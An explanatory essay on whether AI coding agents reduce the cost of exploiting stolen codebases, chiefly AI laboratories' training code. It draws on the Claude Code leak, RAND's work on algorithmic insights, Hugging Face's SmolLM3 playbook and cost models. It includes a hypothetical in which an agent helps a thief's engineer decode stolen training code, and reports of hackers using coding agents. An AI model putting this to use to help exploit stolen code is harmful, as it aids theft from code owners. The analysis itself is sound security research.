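# Whether AI coding assistants lower the cost of exploiting stolen codebases

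## What a thief must do before stolen code is useful

A codebase, or repository, contains the source code that programmers wrote for a system, along with its tests, settings, scripts and version history, which records every change and who made it. A thief can copy a codebase in minutes but may need far longer to put it to use, because programmers rely on tacit knowledge, which is know-how they have not written down. For example, the author of a file may remember that an odd-looking number in it works around a fault in one supplier's hardware, but a thief would see the number without knowing the reason for it.

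Author-dependence is how much outsiders need help from the people who wrote a codebase before they can use it. A small web shop with thorough tests and a common design has little author-dependence. A system that a hundred engineers have changed every day for years, and that runs on machines few others own, probably has a lot. High author-dependence protects the owner even after the code is stolen.

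Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may weaken that protection. A coding assistant is any language-model tool that helps a person read, write or change code. A coding agent is a coding assistant that searches files, runs commands and edits code over many steps by itself. Thieves can use these tools as easily as anyone else. They can also avoid sending the stolen files to the company that made the tool by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers or oversight. How much a stolen codebase is worth depends on whether such tools can replace the help of the people who wrote it, and at what price.

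The codebases that matter most here belong to AI laboratories. They typically contain programs that collect and filter training text, code that defines the model's architecture, and code that spreads training over thousands of chips, including small routines written for one type of chip. Settings files record choices such as the mixture of data and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The codebase also includes code for the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, code for testing models and serving them to customers, and many scripts from old experiments. The trained parameters, training data, logs of past runs and engineers' chat messages are usually stored elsewhere, so a thief who takes only the codebase gets much of the method for building the model but not the trained model itself.

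### From the files to a working system

A thief who has the files must go through seven stages to gain from them: finding the relevant code, understanding it, making it run, porting it, debugging it, extending it and operating it at scale. Real projects go back and forth among these stages.

A thief has to find the code that matters among a large amount that doesn't. A repository might hold four versions of a data filter, three of them failed experiments that nobody deleted. Someone who wrote the code could point to the version in use within a minute, but the thief has to work it out from the dates of changes and from which scripts call which files.

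Reading the right file shows what the code does, but often not why. For example, it may not explain why a filter drops one class of documents, or what the team tried before and why they gave it up. New employees ask colleagues about such things during onboarding, the period in which a newcomer learns a codebase well enough to change it usefully. A thief has to learn the codebase with nobody to ask, though the change history answers some of the questions if the team wrote careful notes.

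A thief must first get the code to run, and code from inside a company tends to depend on private software packages, databases at internal addresses, and a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. An author sharing the code would provide a working setup, or at least name a substitute for each missing piece, but a thief has to work these out without that help. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading-group discussion of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes an exchange about this problem. One participant took Bostrom to be arguing that a research group with access to a rival's code would still need months to change its approach, and asked why it could not simply run the code. The participant added that anyone able to watch a rival that closely was probably a government and could afford a team to reverse-engineer the rest. Another participant answered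 that the code might be specific to computing resources that the group copying it lacked.

If the thief's machines differ from the owner's, the thief must port the code, which means rewriting or adapting it to run in another language, framework or environment. The people who wrote the code can say which of its features the results depend on and which merely reflect the old hardware. Without their help, the thief needs a test oracle, which is any means of checking whether a program's output is right, such as a test suite or a working original. The test suite normally comes with the codebase, but the working original stays on the owner's machines, along with the records of what a correct training run looked like.

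That absence also makes debugging harder. Training code can contain an error and still run to the end, and the only symptom is a somewhat worse model, whereas a crash would give the engineer a place to start looking. A stranger to the code may not suspect a problem that an author who has watched dozens of healthy runs might spot on the first day.

A thief who wants more than a snapshot of the code must also extend it, because the owner keeps improving the original. The original developers know where a new feature fits and which promising ideas have already failed. In an AI laboratory, they also have the research judgment to choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

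Operating at scale is the stage that depends least on the code itself. Frontier-scale training means training a model near the largest size of its day, on thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. Chips fail during the run, and sometimes the model's error rate jumps without warning. Someone then has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change the settings, while the machines continue to cost money. The code's original developers would have routines for handling these problems and experience from earlier runs, but the thief doesn't have their help.

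Some thieves need only some of the seven stages. Someone looking for passwords or security holes can stop after the first two. A rival laboratory may want a single algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. The laboratory can read the relevant files and reimplement the technique in its own codebase, which avoids most of the work of getting the stolen system to run. It still has to check that the technique helps in its own models.

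### Naur's claim about programs

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) gave a general account of why a program's authors matter so much. He argued that because programmers must keep modifying programs as demands change, their proper aim is to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand. He considered this theory, which the team holds in their heads, the real substance of the program. When that team breaks up, the program dies. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur allowed that a new team could revive the program by rebuilding the theory. A thief's copy is dead in this sense from the first day. It may still run, which is enough for some purposes, but most of the work of extending it is rebuilding the theory.

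### The cost as a sum

The thief's total cost is the sum, over the seven stages, of what each one takes in labour, computing and delay:

C = Σᵢ (w·Lᵢ + p·Kᵢ + v·Dᵢ), for i = 1 to 7

Here Lᵢ is the number of hours of skilled work at stage i, and w is the price of an hour. Kᵢ is the computing the stage uses, in chip-hours, and p is the price of a chip-hour. Dᵢ is the number of days the stage delays the gain, and v is the cost to the thief of a day's delay. When two stages overlap, the shared days count once. If the thief cannot complete a necessary stage at any price, the sum is infinite for that purpose. The theft is profitable when the gain from using the code exceeds C plus the cost of the theft itself.

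Author-dependence is the difference between C for a stranger and C for someone who can call the authors. An assistant narrows that difference only if it saves the stranger more hours than it saves the person who already has help. A tool that saves all programmers the same number of hours would leave author-dependence unchanged, though it would still reduce the thief's work.

Some invented figures show why the stages need separate treatment. Suppose a stranger to the code needs 200 hours to understand a module, which costs $30,000 at $150 an hour. If an agent cuts this to 50 hours and uses $2,000 of computing, the total falls to $9,500. In a training run on 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, one wasted day costs $480,000, and saving an engineer's time barely reduces that. At this stage an assistant has to prevent wasted days, which depends more on good decisions than on fast reading.

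The cost of delay is the hardest of the three terms to estimate, because it depends on how fast everyone else is progressing. The question first came up in the debate about AI in connection with delay.

### The 2019 exchange

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, published a post about "soft takeoff", the idea that AI will transform the world over years rather than suddenly. He borrowed AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a lead of 3 years, or even 0.3 years, would matter as much as a 30-year lead did during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thought one AI project might build such a lead by keeping its innovations to itself while using everything others published.

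Leaks and spies were an obvious threat to this scenario. Kokotajlo expected successful spying to become only a little more common than it is now, because human beings in ordinary institutions would still be doing much of it. Theft did not always close a gap quickly, either. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. England, on the other hand, tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, and what people smuggled out, by Kokotajlo's account, was expertise as well as blueprints. (Kokotajlo later found a big mistake in the post's main argument, but the question about stolen code does not hang on it.)

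One commenter thought a thief might also have too little time to learn to use the code as skilfully as its owners. In the Industrial Revolution, people had 30 years to understand and copy what had leaked, which was plenty. For a slower team that obtained the leading team's source code, 3 years might be too short, and 0.3 years even more so. A second commenter replied that people would probably learn how stolen code works faster as innovation in general sped up. More automated testing would help with the basics, and engineers could automate much of the fine-tuning, the adjustment of a trained model, without knowing the code intimately. But the second commenter added that AI might make it easy to generate many candidate architectures, and the bottleneck would then be the time engineers need to develop an intuition for them. The first commenter agreed that this was the bottleneck.

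A little algebra shows what divides them. Let L be the leader's head start and T the time a rival needs to master the stolen code, both in years at the old pace. Let general progress speed up by a factor g and the learning of stolen code by a factor s. Without the theft, the rival would reach the same point after L/g years. The stolen code therefore saves time only if

T/s < L/g

If a rival is 30 years behind and progress speeds up tenfold, the rival can catch up in 3 years without the stolen code. Suppose that learning the code would have taken 10 years before the speed-up. If it still takes 10, the theft is pointless, but if learning also speeds up tenfold, it takes 1 year and the theft saves 2. The doubter feared that the speed-up in learning (s) would lag behind the speed-up in progress (g), and the reply was that the two would rise together. The concession about intuition suggests that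 s may be high for running and testing code but low for the judgment needed to extend it.

Another commenter thought that both were focused on the wrong thing, and that the lasting gaps would be in infrastructure. This commenter recalled that in the age of battleships, a better design gave no large advantage, because every power with enough industry switched to the new type and the race began again. On this view, computing is the thief's main expense, and a thief without enough chips gains little from code that needs them, however well an assistant explains it.

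### Three views and five questions

In 2019 no assistant could work through a large repository by itself. Agents now can, and there are three views on how this affects the value of stolen code. The first is that assistants can replace the missing authors, so C falls at most stages and stolen code becomes more valuable to a thief. The second is that the files don't contain the judgment needed to extend a system and run it at scale, so the costs of doing both stay high. A report on algorithmic insights by RAND, an American research organisation, is relevant to this view. The third is that assistants make code less worth stealing because they also lower the cost of writing a substitute.

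The views differ on five questions, most of which concern a particular stage. The first is how well models understand large codebases they have not seen before, which determines how much work it takes to find and understand the code. The second is how fast people learn an unfamiliar codebase with an assistant's help, since someone on the thief's side must still decide what to do with it. The third is how well agents port, install and debug other people's software. The fourth is whether AI can supply the judgment needed for frontier-scale training, where the most expensive mistakes occur. The fifth is what people have done with leaked or stolen code, from older cases to the leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

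## The view that assistants can replace the missing authors

Engineers put this view bluntly in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. An unsigned essay on the site debugndiscover said that "the technical barrier to understanding a private codebase had collapsed". On Hacker News, a user called treexs wrote, "Just point your agent at this codebase and ask it to find things". Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* went further, arguing that anyone with a Claude subscription can aim an agent at a codebase's tests and "have the logic rebuilt overnight".

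Security researchers and lawyers had already said much the same. RSAC's *From Leak to Breach* (2025), the announcement of a talk at a security conference, warned that AI lets hackers "swiftly analyze years of leaked source code". In Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025), the lawyers Gregory Bombard and A.J. Tibbetts wrote that work which once took specialised expertise and a lot of time now takes minutes. They were describing people who work out a product's secrets from what its maker shows the public, and a thief with the source code has much more to go on. Criminals already have these tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco's Talos group studied records of hackers' sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which the hackers had left exposed online.

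These statements show that the view is common, but they contain few measurements. The case for it rests on three arguments: agents can work out much of what the authors knew, teams now write more of that knowledge down for agents to use, and human authors know less about their code than they used to because AI writes some of it.

### How an agent works through unfamiliar code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the harness. The model writes a command, such as a search for a word. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command.

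An agent asked about a codebase it has never seen usually starts by listing the folders and reading any introduction the owner left at the top level. It then searches the files for words related to the question. When it finds a promising match, it traces which functions call the matching code and which functions that code calls. It also traces where a value comes from and what changes it. The agent can test the resulting provisional explanation by running the code or its tests, often with one thing changed. If the result contradicts the explanation, the agent revises it and looks again.

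It has to work this way because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window must hold the question, every file the agent has opened, the output of every command and the model's own earlier writing. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a line of code takes very roughly ten of them. A codebase of a million lines is then about 10 million tokens, so a window of one million tokens would hold a tenth of it, with no room left for anything else.

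So the agent has to find the part it needs and leave most of the rest unread. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) describes how Claude Code does this. The tool reads at most 2,000 lines of a file at a time and cuts off longer files without warning. One file in Claude Code's own source has 5,594 lines, so an agent would need three reads to see all of it. As the context window fills up, the harness drops old messages, and the agent can lose something it found an hour earlier. Notes make up for some of that loss. A short index stays in the window permanently, and each line points to a longer note on one topic, which the agent opens only when needed. The agent treats its notes as hints and checks them against the code, since they may be outdated or have been wrong from the start.

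A bigger context window only postpones the problem. Turing Post quotes Steve Yegge, an engineer, who compares it to giving a bigger oxygen tank to a diver, who can then stay down longer but still runs out. Another remedy is to use several agents. AkitaOnRails found a mode in Claude Code in which one agent assigns parts of a question to others, which research them in parallel, and then combines their findings.

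In a hypothetical case, an engineer working for a thief is reading a stolen training codebase and notices that after a crash, every machine waits 90 seconds before it loads the last saved copy of the model. The engineer asks an AI agent why, as a new employee would ask the author.

The agent searches for the number 90 and finds a setting for the delay. It follows the setting to the function that loads saved copies, and from there to the function that writes them to shared storage. It first writes in its notes that the wait gives all the machines time to start. To check, it sets the delay to zero and runs a test from the codebase in which four simulated machines recover from a crash. All four are running before any of them starts to load, yet one loads an out-of-date copy, so start-up time can't be the cause. The agent then finds in the version history that someone added the delay two days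 after the team moved to a new storage system, with the message "fix stale restore". It corrects its notes to say that new files on that system take a while to become visible to every machine, and that the delay makes sure all the machines load the same copy. A thief with different storage may be able to remove the delay.

Suppose the author could have answered in five minutes, the engineer alone would have needed two working days, and the agent took half an hour. Without the agent, a stranger would need almost 16 hours more than an employee who can ask the author. The agent cuts that difference to 25 minutes. The employee gains nothing from the agent on this question, so author-dependence falls.

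But the agent still doesn't know why the delay is 90 seconds rather than 30. Perhaps the author remembers a night when files took 80 seconds to appear, but never wrote it down. tianpan.co's *The Expertise Cliff* (2026) argues that every mature codebase depends on undocumented reasons like this, which nobody can recover by reading the code alone, and that agents do so well on new projects because those contain few of them.

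The objection holds when an agent can only read. In the example, the agent needed a test and a change message as well as the code. Without them, it would have kept its first explanation, which was plausible but wrong. An author would have corrected it at once, but a thief may rely on it until something breaks. However, an agent can make up for some of the missing reasons by experiment. It can try a value of 30 seconds and see what happens, as long as a failed attempt takes only a few minutes of computing.

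Lightspeed's *The engine that builds the engine* describes how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, used an agent to extract one function he needed from PyTorch, a large software library for building AI models. The agent read the library's code and produced 150 lines that worked without the rest of the library and ran faster than the original. This resembles what a rival laboratory would do with a single stolen technique. Karpathy's task was easier, though, because PyTorch is public and widely written about, so the model had probably learned a good deal about it in training, and because he could compare the result with a working original.

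### Explanations written for agents

An agent has no access to what people remember, so a team that relies on agents has a strong reason to write things down. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is a detailed first-hand account of an OpenAI team that did so. Three engineers, later seven, spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation.

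Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agent's environment rather than the model, because the environment lacked the tools and structure the agent needed. Anything the agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist". A design decision the engineers had made in a chat thread was as inaccessible to Codex as it would be to someone who joined the company three months later. The team therefore moved more and more of this knowledge into the repository.

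The team began with one big instruction file, which failed because it filled up the context window and its rules went out of date. They replaced it with a table of contents, about 100 lines long, for a folder of documents. The folder contains design documents, product specifications, a list of known weaknesses in the code, and plans for the larger pieces of work, each with a log of the team's decisions. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and properly linked. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

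Someone who stole this repository would get the onboarding material along with the code. The product would also be easier to run than most, because the team had set it up for Codex to start a separate copy for every change, with its own logs and measurements. In some cases Codex had also rewritten part of an outside library inside the repository so that the product would not depend on the original.

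Other developers do some of this too. Claude Code automatically reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the top of a project, so its users have good reason to put their rules there. Even an ordinary comment can hold the kind of detail missing from the 90-second delay. AkitaOnRails quotes one from Claude Code's source, which records that 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 calls to the model every day. The fix was to give up after three failures, and a stranger can learn the reason for that limit from the comment.

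Written explanations also give a thief more places to look. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a training recipe may exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads, each open to a different kind of theft. A team that writes the recipe down for its agents puts a copy of the explanation next to the code. *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, a guide for companies by the law firm Venable, recommends keeping sensitive repositories in separate environments that few people can enter. An owner could similarly store the design notes apart from the code, but the agents must be able to read both, so a thief who takes over an agent's account may get both.

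Such files may hold only part of the authors' knowledge. *Harness Engineering*, an article on software writer Martin Fowler's website, responds to OpenAI's account and describes harnesses as an attempt to make developers' experience explicit, but adds that "they can only go so far". The OpenAI team's method suggests one reason. When Codex got stuck, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add it to the repository. They also recorded review comments and user-reported bugs. This captures knowledge whose absence causes a failure that somebody notices. Mistakes in training code often go unnoticed, so an agent can lack important know-how for months without anyone seeing a reason to write it down.

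The OpenAI team also started from an empty repository, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that others would get the same results without a similar investment. An AI laboratory's training code may be years old, with much of the reasoning behind it in old chat threads. Agents could help document that reasoning, but only if the people who remember it take part. Even a complete recipe has limited value by itself, because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a thief needs enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

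### What people know about code that AI wrote

Naur assumed that the people who write a program understand it better than anyone else. That becomes doubtful when an agent writes the code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that the tool wrote 100% of his recent contributions to it, according to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*. On Lopopolo's team, human review is optional and agents do most of the reviewing. AkitaOnRails found a 3,167-line function in Claude Code, in one of several files that the blogger judged no human could review with confidence.

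A team can stop understanding a program within a few months. The newsletter issue *OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face* describes an engineer who ran a fully automated coding operation for four months in which nobody read the code. The tests kept passing, but the team gradually stopped understanding the system, and fixing this took painstaking manual debugging. The software engineer Addy Osmani calls this gap in understanding "comprehension debt". This is a single secondhand anecdote, but it is plausible, because people who neither write nor read the code have few chances to learn it.

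If the owner's staff can't explain the code either, the thief loses less by being unable to ask them. This lowers author-dependence, but it does not by itself reduce the thief's work. Suppose a change takes a stranger 200 hours and takes someone who can call the authors 40 hours, a difference of 160. If the authors have lost track of the code, the second figure might rise to 150. The difference is then only 50 hours, but the stranger still needs 200, so the thief benefits only from having a slower competitor.

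The thief's own cost falls only if agent-written code is also easier for agents to read. The code from Lopopolo's team probably is, because the engineers organised the repository to suit Codex, even where the result didn't match human taste. A thief with a similar model could then explore the code about as well as the owner can. Where nobody has organised the repository this way, AI-written code may be harder for everyone to read. Codex tends to copy existing patterns in a repository, including bad ones, and Lopopolo's team at one point spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

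Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimated that around 1,000 employees at the leading American AI companies had fairly broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean expected the number with access to the latest secrets to reach about 2,000 through 2026, then fall to about 200 in 2027 as AI took over more of the research and companies restricted what their staff could see. With so few people left to bribe or hire away, a spy would have more reason to steal the files. But the forecast is about who will have access to the secrets, and the 200 people who remain might understand them very well.

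Owners also keep knowledge that doesn't depend on having written the code. People on Lopopolo's team decide what to build next, turn users' complaints into requirements and judge whether the result is good enough. They can also relearn a forgotten part of the code by watching the live product in use. A thief has only the snapshot and whatever the team wrote down about its decisions. Lopopolo's team was itself still learning where human judgment adds the most and how to put it into a form that agents can use.

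## The view that the needed judgment is not in the files

A codebase can contain every instruction for training a model but not the experience an engineer needs to judge whether those instructions will work with other data, other chips and less money. People who hold this view can accept that assistants make stolen code much easier to read, but they doubt that reading it was the main obstacle to using it.

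Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND explain why the value of stolen material depends so much on the thief. A thief can run a model from its stolen parameters at once, but has to build something with a stolen algorithmic insight. The insight, however, can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A thief who stole the method before it was published would have had no working model, but could have improved any language model they were able to train. This is why, as noted earlier, a thief needs computing power, data and engineering talent to carry out a stolen recipe. A thief without these might still sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap.

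RAND did not test that condition. The study drew on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco with 20 experts, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, as well as eight interviews and a targeted literature search. The experts discussed what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences help. Most of them worked in security, and RAND's table of their expertise has one entry for AI research. The researchers state that they do not try to measure the impact of any theft. The condition is a sensible premise from people who know a lot about stealing secrets, but it needs support from other sources.

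### How much the recipe matters without the computing

Some of that support comes from a statistical study of finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses training and test data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It divides the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, into four parts: the computing used in training, industry-wide progress, advantages particular to one developer, and an unexplained remainder. For the best models, computing accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

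By their estimates, ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Suppose the owner's model scores 80%, and a thief copies the method perfectly but has a hundredth of the compute. The log-odds would fall by 1.58, so the thief's model would score roughly 45%.

This supports RAND on computing power but is weak evidence about judgment. A result from Mertens and colleagues is more relevant. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th percentile. Teams inside one company presumably share a good deal of code, so having the code can't be all that makes a run efficient. But the figure overstates the role of judgment. Some of the models were probably specialised for tasks that the exam doesn't cover. The estimate of computing also counts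 only a model's own size and training text, so it understates the computing behind a small model that learned from a larger one.

A thief with little computing power may also gain less from the same insight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small improvements that together came to less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. The large gains came from the move to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both gains increase with computing power, so they have helped the largest developers most.

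A rival as well equipped as the owner, however, is not held back by a shortage of computing. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Such a thief has the most to gain from the recipe, provided its engineers can make it work.

### What a training codebase leaves out

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what engineers know that their files may not show. In it, Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models and tools, describes how its team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens of text. The company also published many of the settings files, so readers can compare them with the team's account.

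Failed experiments are the most obvious gap in the files. When the team trained SmolLM3 to handle longer documents, it tried adding more books, articles and artificial texts. None of this beat the existing mixture, so the team kept it, and the final settings show no sign of the attempts. A thief could easily have the same idea and pay to test it again. When RAND's researchers sorted the experts' remarks by theme, one theme was the importance of knowing what does not work. The commit history may help, since it often preserves scripts for abandoned experiments, which an agent can list in minutes. But a script shows only that somebody planned a test. The outcome is in the logs, which companies usually store elsewhere, though an engineer may have written "no gain" in the commit message that removed the script.

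The reasons for settings are often missing too. One of SmolLM3's settings, which affects how the model represents word order, is 5 million. The team had also tried 10 million, which slightly improved the score on a long-document test but made the model worse at some short tasks, such as school mathematics problems. A one-line comment could have recorded this result. Without it, an agent can try other values, as it could with the 90-second delay in the earlier example.

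Such experiments can be misleading, however. Another setting stops the model from connecting a word to unrelated documents that share its training sequence. It made almost no difference in a test on a small model with short sequences, but the team turned it on anyway because it matters for speed once the sequences become long. A thief who repeated the small test would conclude that the setting was useless and might remove it, which would slow training much later in the run.

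It can also be hard to tell which code is dead. That same setting is off in the file for one of Hugging Face's test runs and on in another, and a thief with both files would have to find out which choice was kept. The launch scripts and the dates of changes usually show this. It is harder to tell when an engineer typed an option by hand when starting the run, because then only the run's log records the choice.

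Hugging Face saved a great deal of money because its engineers knew what a healthy training run looks like. SmolLM3's loss, the measure of error tracked during training, looked fine, but the model's test scores were lower than the team expected. The team compared them with scores from saved copies of SmolLM2, the model's smaller predecessor, and found that the larger model was hardly doing better. A fault in the code that divides the model among chips had left half of its parameters badly initialised. The team restarted after 1 trillion tokens, losing about 9% of the computing planned for the full run. If it had continued, it would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

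A codebase may hold some of this knowledge in its monitoring code. Hugging Face expected its machines to process between 13,500 and 14,000 tokens a second, and a thief might find such a range in the rules for automatic alerts, though it would apply only to similar machines. The saved copies of the old model, which revealed the fault, are not source code. A thief could use an open model for comparison instead, and Hugging Face recommends asking the makers of open models for copies saved during training. This comparison is less useful to a thief who is trying to train something better than any open model.

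Knowing what to try next is the hardest thing to get from the files. Hugging Face warns that an engineer who can run experiments well must still know which ones are worth running. It says people learn to train models by doing it, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Stealing a codebase doesn't give the thief that practice. A repository organised for agents, like the one Lopopolo's team built, may contain plans and a log of decisions that would be useful for a while, but they show only what looked promising at the time of the theft, and the first surprising result may call for a new plan.

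The playbook also contains evidence against the view it illustrates. By publishing it, Hugging Face made much of the general craft public, so a thief's engineers can learn that part without stealing anything. The playbook also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. It advises teams to start from a proven design because they inherit the lessons of everyone who worked on it. A thief who runs the stolen recipe unchanged benefits in the same way from the owner's failed experiments, without knowing what they were.

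Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a case that suggests how much money a finished training recipe can save. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded its earlier research and experiments. Someone able to repeat the run exactly would avoid the cost of that research. A thief who has to use different chips, different data or a larger model would need to spend much more to make up for the missing judgment. Few thieves can avoid all three changes, since a codebase normally comes without the training data.

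### The limit on what faster reading can save

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on the argument. It gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that goes faster, s is how many times faster it goes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. In an invented example, a thief's engineers need 1,000 hours to put a stolen training system to use, including 600 to understand it. If an assistant makes understanding the system five times faster, those 600 hours become 120. The other 400 remain, so the whole job takes 520 hours and goes about 1.9 times faster. Even if understanding the system took no time, the job would still take 400 hours, so it can go at most 2.5 times faster.

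The assistant saves only on labour. At $150 an hour, the 480 hours it saves are worth $72,000. If the project also needs $1 million of computing for test runs, the total cost falls by roughly 6%, from $1.15 million to about $1.08 million.

The limit depends heavily on what the thief wants. For someone searching the code for passwords, understanding might be 95% of the work, which would raise the limit from a speedup of 2.5 times to 20 times. The limit also applies only if assistants don't speed up the rest of the work. If they halved the other 400 hours, the total would drop to 320 hours, making the job about 3.1 times faster.

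Understanding code better can save machine time as well as labour. An error in the code ruined the first trillion tokens of SmolLM3's training, and an agent that read the code carefully might have found it before the run began. The argument from Amdahl's law is strongest when the mistake is a poor decision that the code carries out correctly.

### Insights that fit in a few lines

A thief who wants only one good idea may not need most of those 1,000 hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves point out that some insights fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Others need tens of thousands of lines, but the researchers see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. People at their workshop thought even the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,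 spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken the argument further in a 2024 essay on AI lab security, part of *Situational Awareness*. People at trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thought many key AI secrets were just as easy to pass on. He estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

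Some improvements do consist of a single number, which anyone who stole it could type in. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate in a training recipe that many researchers had copied, and a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast.

Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure, however, is the combined value of many secrets. He assumed that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so a tenfold advantage takes two years of an entire field's discoveries. He also expected the laboratories to find a few breakthroughs as important as the language model itself, and one of those could be short and enormously valuable. Most of the other secrets would be worth much less each, so a thief would need to collect many of them.

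The thief also has to find the valuable parts of the code. An employee who sells a secret can point to the right lines, but a stolen codebase may not mark them as valuable. An agent could compare the code with published methods and list every difference. Suppose it found 200, and a fair test of each cost $5,000 in computing. Testing each one separately would cost $1 million, and testing combinations would cost more. An experienced researcher might pick out the 20 worth testing and spend $100,000.

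Tests of training methods are easy to get wrong. Inventors of new optimizers (the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters) had often claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning every method carefully. None was more than 1.4 times as fast, and on models with 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast. Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. The ranking could also change during a run, so an engineer who stopped a test early to save money might choose the wrong method.

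Copying the settings from one optimizer to another didn't work either. One setting worked best near 0.1 for AdamW and near 0.6 for a similar method. Even careful tests can favor different optimizers when run on different machines. Another group ranked the optimizers differently from Wen and colleagues, who attributed most of the disagreement to the amount of text each group processed per training step, a choice that probably reflected the groups' different hardware. The owner's best optimizer may likewise not be the best for a thief with different chips.

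Still, a thief has better evidence that a method works than someone reading a published claim. If a leading laboratory uses a method in its main training runs, its engineers have probably tested it at great expense. Methods discovered on small models also sometimes prove useful for much larger ones, as did the optimizer Muon, which came out of a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

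*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) used that contest to test whether agents could reproduce a known insight from a description. Each of 19 tasks gave an agent the training program behind one record and asked it to match the next. The agent could also receive hints in the form of pseudocode, ordinary text or a short paper. Its score was the share of the speed-up it recovered, so if the record had fallen from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reached nine scored 50%. Agents built on models from early 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

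Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result describes an earlier stage of the technology. The test is also closer to the situation of a spy who has overheard an idea than to that of a thief who has the code and can copy the working lines after finding them. In Aschenbrenner's comparison, the person who learns the secret in an hour works for a competing trading firm and already knows the business. A rival AI laboratory similarly has its own experts, so it can use a short insight quickly and has less need of an assistant to replace the code's authors.

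## The view that assistants make code less worth stealing

A rival that wants a codebase's functionality can write its own version instead of stealing the code. Theft makes sense only if using the stolen code costs less than writing a substitute, and coding assistants lower both costs. If substitutes become cheap enough, theft saves too little to be worth the risk.

The software consultant Schwab argues in *AI Did Not Kill Software IP* (2026) that most private code never gave its owner much of an advantage. A capable developer can now recreate routine code in hours, so keeping it secret matters less than many executives believe. Schwab thinks companies confuse the cost of replacing a system with its strategic value, since a system can take months to rebuild and still contain nothing special.

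Schwab was writing for managers who worry about developers pasting code into chatbots, and the article doesn't discuss theft. But the argument readily applies to theft too, because a competitor has little reason to steal code it can write cheaply. Schwab makes exceptions for novel methods tied to private data, datasets that competitors can't easily recreate, and test suites that capture scarce expert judgment. An AI laboratory's codebase probably has more of these than an ordinary company's.

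### How much theft saves

Suppose building a system from scratch takes 100 person-months and putting a stolen copy to use takes 40, so theft saves 60. If assistants cut the work for both jobs to a fifth, building takes 20 person-months, using the stolen copy takes 8, and theft saves 12. Building still takes 2.5 times as much work as using the stolen copy, but the saving has fallen by 80%.

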